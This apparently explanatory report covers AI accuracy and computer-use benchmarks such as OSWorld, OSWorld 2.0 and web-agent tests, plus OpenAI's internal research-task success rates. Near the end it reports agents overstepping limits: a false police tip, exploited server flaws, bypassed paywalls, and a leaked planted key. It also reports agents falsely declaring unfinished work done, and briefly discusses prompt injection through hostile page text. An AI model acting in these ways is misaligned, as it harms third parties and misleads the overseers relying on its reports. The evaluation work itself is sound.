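AI companies can measure errors on the questions that their customers ask. For GPT-5, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and used another model with web access to find and check the claims in their answers. The share of answers with at least one major factual error was:

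| Model | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% |
| o3 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.8% |

These are better estimates of what users experience than the rates on AA-Omniscience, though they come from the company that sells the models. People who assessed the same claims agreed with the checking model only 75% of the time. OpenAI looked into the disagreements and found that the checking model tended to catch errors the people had missed.

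In March 2026, OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those by GPT-5.2, but whole answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The prompts came from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, so neither percentage applies to ChatGPT's answers in general. A gap between the two percentages is normal when answers contain many claims. For example, if an answer has 20 claims and each independently has a 5% chance of being false, the answer has a 64% chance of containing an error. Making each claim a third less likely to be false cuts that chance to 49%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

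## How models operate a computer and how they passed the human score on a desktop test

To duplicate two slides or delete a browser's cookies, a model has to operate a program, and many programs can only be operated through windows, menus and buttons made for people. OSWorld, the best-known test of this skill, gives models short tasks on an ordinary desktop. In 2024, the best model completed 12% of them and people completed 72%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86%.

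### Looking, clicking and looking again

Computer use runs in the same kind of loop as bug fixing, but the model receives screenshots instead of text files. The scaffold sends the model an instruction and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, and the scaffold performs it and sends back a new screenshot showing the result.

In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models write their actions as lines of Python code. The command `click(300, 540)` clicks at a point 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top, and `write('text')` types at the cursor. A model can also wait for a slow program, announce that it has finished, or declare the task impossible. Otherwise the run ends at a step limit, which was 15 in the first experiments and is now usually 100. A step can contain more than one click, because a line of code can include a loop. Anthropic's *What's new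 in Claude Opus 5.5* also mentions batch actions, which combine several actions in one reply.

Each step requires two skills: planning what to do and finding where on the screen to do it, which researchers call grounding. To make a word bold, the agent has to work out that it should select the word and press the bold button, then find that button on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If it clicks beside the button, it fails even if its plan was perfect.

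Some systems split the work between two models. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the benchmark's official page, describes a common arrangement in which a general model plans and a specialized one locates the elements. Results from July 2025 for OpenAI's o3, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* copies from the official records, show how much this could help:

| Step limit | o3 alone | o3 with a separate locating model |
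|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but o3 was clearly much better at planning actions than at clicking in the right place. The best general models no longer need this help. Fable 5, working alone from screenshots, scores higher than all but one of the combined systems on the same leaderboard.

### Other ways to control a program

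Many programs supply an accessibility tree, a list of everything on the screen, mainly for use by screen readers and similar aids. It gives each element's name and position, so even a model that can't process images can use it. The full list can run to millions of tokens, so Xie and colleagues kept only visible, relevant elements, with the type, name, text, position and size of each. They also tried drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot so a model could pick a number instead of giving coordinates.

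| What the model received (2024) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element list | 12.2% | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| Screenshot | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Both | 12.2% | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | 11.8% | 4.6% | 7.8% |

The element list more than doubled the scores of the two GPT models, which suggests that they had trouble finding things by sight. It did not raise Gemini's score, and the numbered boxes helped only some models.

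An agent can also avoid much of the clicking by writing code. One OSWorld task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this by hand or with a menu command, but a short script can change the file directly. In Yutori's copy of the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside a system from the company Pointer that lets it write code. The system may also have helped in other ways.

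The fourth route is an interface built for software. The agent sends a structured request and gets a structured reply, as the customer-service agents in τ-bench did when they looked up bookings. The agent doesn't have to read a screen or find a button, but it can use only the functions a programmer has made available. An agent that works through the screen can in principle use any program a person can.

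These routes are hard to separate in a test. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two packages for handling data and spreadsheets during an OSWorld run, even though its scaffold included no tool for running code. A "screen-only" score can therefore include some programming.

### One OSWorld task from instruction to check

OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. They involve a web browser, an email program, office software, an image editor, a media player and a code editor, and 101 of the tasks need more than one program. Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because the requested feature doesn't exist, and the right response is to say so. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours collecting and checking the tasks. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive, which often causes technical trouble, so many testers use only the other 361.

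Each run takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset afterwards. In one task that Xie and colleagues describe, the user asks the agent to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. A set-up program first puts the spreadsheet and pictures of several receipts on the desktop, then opens the spreadsheet. The agent has to find the receipts, read them and enter the expenses in the right cells.

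When the agent signals that it has finished, a checking program brings the spreadsheet window to the front and retrieves the file. It compares the sheet with a correct version, allowing near matches in certain cells. In another task, a user asks the agent to remove any cookies Amazon has saved, and the program checks whether the browser still has cookies from that site. The program checks only the final state, so an agent can succeed in a way nobody expected.

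Most of the tasks require few actions. Epoch AI cites an analysis of the minimum number of clicks, text entries and key presses needed for each one. The median is six, enough to fill the background of a picture with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and recording the scores, takes 104.

People scored between 70% and 75% on every group of programs, while the scores of the 2024 models varied far more from group to group. GPT-4, which had the best overall score at 12.2%, completed about a quarter of the tasks in the code and image editors but only 3% of those that involved several programs.

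### The climb from 12% to 90%

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains why OSWorld needed repairs within 15 months. Websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors. Some instructions were vague, such as a request for a "green background" that didn't specify the shade, and some checking programs rejected good solutions. A team of about ten people dealt with about 300 reported problems, mostly by changing the checks rather than the tasks. The repaired test, OSWorld-Verified, came out on 28 July 2025.

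The next table combines results that the OSWorld team has verified, as copied by Yutori, with companies' own figures from Steel.dev's *OSWorld*. Every row except the first is for OSWorld-Verified.

| Date | Model or system | Score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | OSWorld team, original test |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 (planner with code) | 60.8% | OSWorld team |
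| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | OSWorld team |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Anthropic |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | OSWorld team |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | OSWorld team |
| By 11 October 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Alibaba |

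When AI passed the human score of 72.4% on OSWorld depends on which results are counted. TheAGI Company reported 76.3% in October 2025 for a system it had trained on the benchmark's virtual machines. The first verified result above the human score was 72.6% in December 2025, from a system that made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February 2026, beating the human score by about one task, and GPT-5.4 beat it by about nine tasks in March.

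The system that scored 90.2% is an agentic framework, which organizes one or more models into a fixed workflow, and it can write code. Its score and Fable 5's 86.0% each come from a single run. With 361 tasks, Wilson's formula gives Fable 5 a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 89%, so comparing its score with Qwen3.8-Max's doesn't give good evidence that either model is better.

Developers now mostly use another test for their newest models. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, which Vellum reproduces, uses OSWorld 2.0. According to Epoch AI, this is a separate set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

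### Who the humans were

The 72.4% human score came from computer science students with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks or used the programs. Web pages about AI often describe it as an expert score; gentic.news, for example, calls it a "human-expert baseline". The students' median time per task was just under two minutes, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that much of the extra time went on learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. Someone who edits pictures or spreadsheets every day might do considerably better.

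The human score also predates the repairs to the test. When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, it compared the new model results with the human score from the original study. If vague instructions and faulty checks had caused some of the human failures, fixing them should have raised the human score too. The original study doesn't analyse why people failed, so the size of this effect is unknown. If half of their failures came from faults that have since been fixed, people would score about 86% on the repaired test, level with Fable 5.

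Fable 5's lead of about 13 points is too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that the model does better on these small tasks than a capable person who is new to the software, but not that it does better than an experienced user.

### Steps, attempts and scaffolds

The models of 2024 had only 15 steps, too few for some of the longer tasks unless an agent combined several actions in one step. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from having more than 50, presumably because it was already stuck by then. Part of the rise in scores since 2024 therefore comes from a higher step limit, which helps only models that can use the extra steps.

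Extra attempts raise scores too. Agent S3, a system from Simular, scored 62.6% with GPT-5 when it tried each task once and 69.9% when it could choose from ten tries. This makes the December 2025 result a poor comparison with people. Anthropic's 85.0% for Fable 5 is an average over five runs with one attempt per task in each, so it doesn't depend on retries.

Changes to the scaffold have raised scores by almost as much as a new model. Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4% when Anthropic retested it with a revised scaffold. According to Steel.dev, this scaffold has a repaired tool for enlarging part of the screen and lets the model write up to 128,000 tokens per turn. Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the OSWorld team's records and 78.5% with Anthropic's revised scaffold. AlgeriaTech's *A Release Aimed at Agents, Not Chat* gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 78.0%, apparently from its launch,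 while gentic.news gives 82.8% after a similar scaffold update.

Scores can rise five or six points without any change to the model, so small differences between companies are hard to interpret. R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, but the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, and the 6.3-point gap could be mostly due to the scaffolds. This objection is weaker for Fable 5's lead over people, because that lead is about twice as large and the OSWorld team's own figure for the model agrees with Anthropic's.

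### Faulty tasks and tasks that hardly need the screen

Even after the repairs, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. It inspected every task when the best scores were close to 70%, and counted only problems that both of its reviewers agreed on. In one task, the user asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the checking program also requires the pick-up and return times to be noon. In another, the user says a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little, but the program accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

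If no agent could pass any of the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 90%, which the top system has already reached. The actual maximum is less certain, because lax checks can pass incorrect work and the OSWorld team has kept correcting tasks. Even so, the test is close to saturated, and a gain of another point or two would be weak evidence of which system is better.

Many more instructions are merely ambiguous. One asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. On some slides, several boxes form a single group, so it isn't clear which one is "first". The intended reading was to align the text in the top box. Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about whether this task was fair, and people familiar with slides were more likely to find such instructions clear. An assistant needs to guess what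 its user means, but it may fail a task like this for reasons unrelated to operating the software.

The test has also kept changing. The July 2025 release altered most of the instructions or checks, and by the time of Epoch's review the team had changed another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of tasks rely on live websites, so they may become harder or impossible without anyone editing them. When a correction makes an impossible task possible, models' scores go up although the models are no better.

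Nearly half of the tasks in OSWorld need little clicking. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, typed commands and scripts can replace much of the work on the screen. A model could therefore gain many points by improving only at programming.

High scores still require skill at using the screen. Fable 5 failed 14% of the test. Even if all those failures fell among the 55% of tasks that scripts can't shorten much, it would have completed about three quarters of those tasks (41 of 55 percentage points). The same calculation for a model that scored 50% gives only about 9%, so scores from the middle of 2025 were much weaker evidence of this skill.

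Companies can also train for OSWorld, as TheAGI Company did. The correct files are public, so an agent with internet access could in theory download them during a test. Epoch knows of no case of this happening and rates the risk of contamination as medium.

### The record on websites

Scores on website tests rose similarly, though one of these tests was badly misleading. WebArena, introduced in 2023, has 812 tasks on copies of sites such as a shop and a discussion forum, which testers run themselves so that the pages stay the same. Its creators reported that the best GPT-4 agent scored 14% and people scored 78%. Xie and colleagues gave 100 of the tasks to students, who scored 88% with a median time of 35 seconds per task. Some of the ten-point difference between the two groups of people may be due to the choice of tasks.

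By early 2025, developers of several agents were reporting scores near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 popular live websites. Xue and colleagues, in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), concluded that such results were far too optimistic. WebVoyager covered few sites, and a simple agent that relied on web search could do many of its tasks. The researchers built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the runs. OpenAI's Operator scored 61%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for it on WebVoyager. Several other recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

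Later WebVoyager scores, such as the 97.1% that gentic.news lists for H Company's Surfer 2, are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar sites. Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, has a harder test that includes filling in forms, reading PDFs and combining information from several live sites. The company's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 tasks, 12 points more than GPT-5.5, at an average cost of $5.81 per task.

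## Where computer use still fails

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified, but it completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. The newer tasks require finished pieces of work, such as an expense claim with the right receipts attached.

### What OSWorld 2.0 asks for

The 108 tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) include filling in visa applications, editing videos and designing machine parts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first OSWorld. The 1.6-hour figure is a rough estimate, because two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (clicks, typed text, commands and so on) per task, compared with about 30 on the older test.

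The researchers built 31 websites for the test, including imitations of email, banking and team chat services, so that the pages stay the same from run to run. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent has to ask the user, played by a language model, for something it needs. About 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators who had learned the software from tutorials and manuals, so the tasks carefully imitate professional work but are not records of it.

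The grader checks the final result of each run against an average of 27 weighted checkpoints. The partial score is the share of the marks the agent earns. Full completion, the figure Epoch AI charts, means passing every checkpoint. Programs do most of the grading, but a language model judges about 12% of the marks, such as those for whether an edited image looks right.

Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, more than twice its completion rate. One missed checkpoint makes a task incomplete. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints, its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete only a quarter of the tasks (0.95^27 = 0.25).

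Real checkpoints are not independent. With a 54.8% chance on each one, Opus 4.8 would have completed almost nothing, yet it completed a fifth of the tasks. Since those tasks earned full marks, its average on the rest was

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 43%

On average, the tasks it failed were therefore far from complete. The partial score also does not reliably predict how many tasks an agent completes. In versions that could send several actions at once, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 49%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

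### Results by task length

The researchers divided the tasks into five groups by estimated human time. GPT-5.5 completed none of the longest ones.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 6 | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 4 | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 4 | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0 | 0.0% |

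In groups this small, a single extra success adds 4 to 6 percentage points. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 43% for the shortest tasks and 0% to 18% for the longest, so the differences between neighbouring groups mean little. Combining groups gives a clearer result. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks shorter than 137 minutes and only one of the 38 longer ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. (The groups add up to 15 completed tasks, although an overall rate of 13.0% corresponds to 14.)

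Agents also struggle with some short tasks. The published percentages imply that nine tasks would take a person less than half an hour. The agents averaged more than 70% of the marks on only one of the nine, and less than 30% on four. Some short tasks are hard because the screen keeps changing. On a hotel booking site, for example, an advertisement drifts across the page. A person can close it easily, but by the time the agent has studied a screenshot and clicked, the close button has moved.

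### Scores up to late 2026

Steel.dev collects results from the researchers, AI companies and other testers. The next table gives the main ones listed in late November.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | none listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
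| GPT-6.1 Sol | none listed | 70.5% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none listed | 69.2% | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |

Agents have clearly improved since June, but how much is uncertain. XLANG Lab changed some tasks and grading in an August release, and Anthropic made further changes before testing Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's 41.7% is therefore not directly comparable with Muse Spark 1.3's 32.0%.

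The offline tasks, a subset that works without an internet connection, don't seem much easier than the full set. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the offline tasks. On the full set, it scored 70.6% in Anthropic's run and 68.3% in the run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark.

If Anthropic's changes made little difference, Fable 5.1 now completes two tasks in five and averages 62% of the marks on the others. It leaves less for a person to finish than Opus 4.8 did, but the person still has to work out what is missing.

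The list had no results for Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This is indirect evidence about computer use, because only about a third of the exam's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

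OSWorld 2.0 also covers only one operating system. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a November study of agents on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. In that study, too, agents were well behind people on long tasks.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a user who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges in a bank account and the employer's rules in an open document. The user's employee number appears only in an earlier claim.

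The agent in the published example first read the rules, and by step 9 it had found the account code for each type of expense and the list of documents to upload. It then opened the receipts, including one for four nights in Menlo Park that listed a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent had to pick the right number. At step 139 it found the employee number in the earlier claim, and at step 249 it compared the receipts with the bank records. It wrote a short program to put pictures of the evidence into three documents, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim at step 492.

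The claim earned 76% of the marks, but a finance office would probably have sent it back. It had errors in the location used for the daily allowance and was missing a few images from the attachments, and the agent submitted it without catching these errors. The agent had read what to upload more than 480 steps earlier. XLANG Lab found that agents often keep such details only in their compressed reasoning, where they can disappear before the agent needs them.

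### Late messages, unasked questions and early finishes

In another task, the agent must prepare purchase orders by following a manager's rules, which are in a team chat. While the agent is working, the manager posts an exception for one camera. A later message raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message and correct any orders it affects.

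GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's interface and kept the sheet intact, but it missed a late approval for a colleague's software. Neither model had trouble finding buttons. The two errors reflect a wider difference between the models. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code or direct file edits in 77 of the 108 tasks, while Opus 4.7 did so in 15.

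Sometimes an agent should ask before continuing. In a visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. Opus 4.7 pointed out the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and checked it before submitting. It still lost marks because of a fault in the grading. Only six tasks test whether an agent asks when it should, which is too few to rank the models on this skill.

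Agents of all kinds, including those that use computers, often report unfinished work as done. GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in each run, and people then checked the labels. In 83% of GPT-5.5's own runs and 80% of Opus 4.7's, the agent stopped too early or declared the task finished when it wasn't. Every model devoted less than 7% of its effort to recovering from and repairing mistakes.

As on the first OSWorld, a higher step limit helps only some agents. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a partial score of 46.7% with 150 steps and 49.5% with either 300 or 500. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped by itself, and ran out of steps or time in only one of its 108 runs. Opus 4.7, limited to one action per step, rose from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500.

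The test itself may have caused some of the failures. The labels suggest that in about 40% of the runs by these two models, the grader may have recorded a different state from the one the agent saw or intended, for example because a web session had expired. The true completion rates could therefore be somewhat higher. But this would not explain the messages the agents missed or the questions they didn't ask, which show up in the records of what they did.

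### Speed and cost

In 2025, an agent could take 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that takes a person less than 30 seconds. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) investigated the delay by timing an agent called Agent S2 on 37 tasks from the first OSWorld. The agent used GPT-4.1 to plan each step and then check whether it had worked. Planning and checking took 75% to 94% of the total time, depending on the program. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took only a few per cent.

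Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agent sent the model its whole history at every step. An unnecessary step therefore takes time and slows down the steps after it.

To count unnecessary steps, two graduate students worked out an efficient route through all 369 tasks. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as these routes required. The researchers combined speed and success in one score:

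score = (1/n) Σ r × (steps needed / steps taken)

Here n is the number of tasks, and r is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored 28.2% on this measure. If a group of actions that needs only one look at the screen counts as a single step, the score falls to 17.4%. The students' routes are close to the shortest possible, so an ordinary person would not score 100% either.

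Newer agents combine several actions in one reply. When Opus 4.8 did this, it looked at the screen and replied 103 times per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 190 times when it didn't. The cost fell only from about $76 to $72 per task, because the model still wrote nearly as much.

Faster models have made a bigger difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of running times, Astra earned 72.6% of the marks in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% in about 75 minutes. A person would typically need about 96 minutes, but would be expected to finish the job. If someone then spends an hour finding and fixing the agent's mistakes, all the time saved is lost.

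Each completed task also costs more than the price per attempt, because most attempts fail. Dividing that price by the completion rate gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 and about $200 for GPT-5.5. Sai, a newer agent from Simular, cost $15.70 per attempt and completed 28.25% of tasks, or about $56 per completed task. Simular reported those results itself and helped create the benchmark. None of these figures includes the cost of checking which tasks the agent completed.

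### Errors on live websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page had a form for submitting tips about the case. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact details blank.

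Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions protects only against those its writers anticipated, so the model could send false information to the police without misreading the screen or breaking a listed rule.

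The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, and told the police the following week. They called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic published its account on 9 October, along with other cases. In one, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In others, models exploited software flaws on outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until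 it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same habit in OSWorld 2.0, bypassing the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs, for example by forcing a program to close. GPT-5.5 dealt with the drifting advertisement by searching the booking site's code for hidden functions and calling them directly, and it got full marks for this. The published cases on live websites don't show how common such behaviour is, because Anthropic has not also reported how many runs had no problems.

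The newest laboratory figures suggest that it can be reduced. OpenAI tested models on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and reported these rates of harmful or unintended outcomes:

| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |

The rates would be much lower on ordinary tasks. OpenAI designed the test, and its own model ranked first. An automatic reviewer that checks actions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, so some of the protection can come from outside the model.

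### Hostile text on a page

People can also deliberately make an agent misbehave by putting text on a web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction. This can happen because the same model receives both the page's text and the user's instructions as input. OpenAI's rates don't measure this risk separately.

In June 2026, Anthropic tested how well its models resist attacks when working as agents. On the computer-use tests, Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. This ranking suggests that resistance to attack has not kept pace with skill, since Fable 5's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was about 10 points higher than Opus 4.8's. The ranking doesn't show how often hostile text succeeds, but even a low success rate could be worthwhile for an attacker, who can put the same text on many pages and wait for many agents to read it.

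### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate does not distinguish harmless failures from irreversible ones, and a partial score can favour the more harmful failure. For example, one agent might leave an expense claim as a draft and ask its user about the daily allowance, while another submits the claim with the wrong amount. The second agent may score higher if some checkpoints require a submitted claim, even though its user may not know the amount is wrong.

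An agent can also complete a task and still do lasting damage. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine learning project and publish its code. One of the files contained a fake secret access key that the researchers had planted. The agent saw the key, treated it as part of the program and published it. The run earned full marks because all the requested work was there. If the key had been real, anyone who copied it could have used it until the owner replaced it, even after the file was deleted.

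The researchers caught the leak with a separate safety check. They wrote eight such checks for a subset of the tasks, to detect damage such as corrupted documents and full disks. None of them would detect an agent sending a confidential email to the wrong person.

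## How test scores compare with results on real work

OpenAI records how often AI agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%.

METR's tests suggest much higher success rates. In November, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours. If success declined with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 79% of the tasks in the shorter group and 72% of those in the longer one.

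### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI described its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and published the October figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). An AI agent examines staff sessions with coding agents and judges whether each task succeeded. The results cover only tasks for which the examining agent could find out what happened. Nobody times a person on the same work, so a task's length is an estimate of how long a person would need, and a bad estimate can put a task in the wrong group.

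Leaving out uncertain outcomes can bias the rate in either direction. For example, if the agent could not determine the outcome of a fifth of the tasks, a measured rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37%, if all those tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded.

The November percentages are for work that agents did on their own. In practice, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention. So an agent that would fail alone may still finish the job after a correction or two. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks because the intern works under human direction.

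Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with two from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Inference code runs a trained model to produce answers.

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
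| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Results differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure for August to October. Human time is a poor guide to difficulty when the tasks are so different. Monitoring a training run can take hours of a person's day but involve very few decisions, while an hour of work on inference code may involve dozens.

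### What researchers choose to delegate

Every model gets the same tasks in a benchmark, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in those choices, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

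Suppose a team gives its agents 100 tasks, 20 on monitoring and 80 on inference code. At the rates in the table, the agents complete 36 of them. If the team learns what agents are good at and changes the mix to 50 and 50, they complete 52, although the agents haven't improved. The success rate can also fall while agents get better, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. The September report found that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time.

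These choices also affect task length. In March, a cautious researcher might have split a six-hour job into three parts and checked each one, adding three tasks to the two-to-four-hour group. By October, the same researcher might have handed over the whole job, adding one task to the longer group. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence of how agents perform on the work they currently receive, but weaker evidence of how fast the agents are improving.

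A fixed task removes this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and a script's running time can be measured immediately. The speed-up could be quite different in research where results take longer to get or are harder to judge.

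### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google DeepMind published its data with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, in a chart similar to OpenAI's but for one period only. (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.)

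Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI, at about nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, at about six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam thinks the gap is growing every month.

Those nine and six hours are estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a general score. METR did not measure them directly. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five additional points on the index, so an error of five points would double or halve the estimate.

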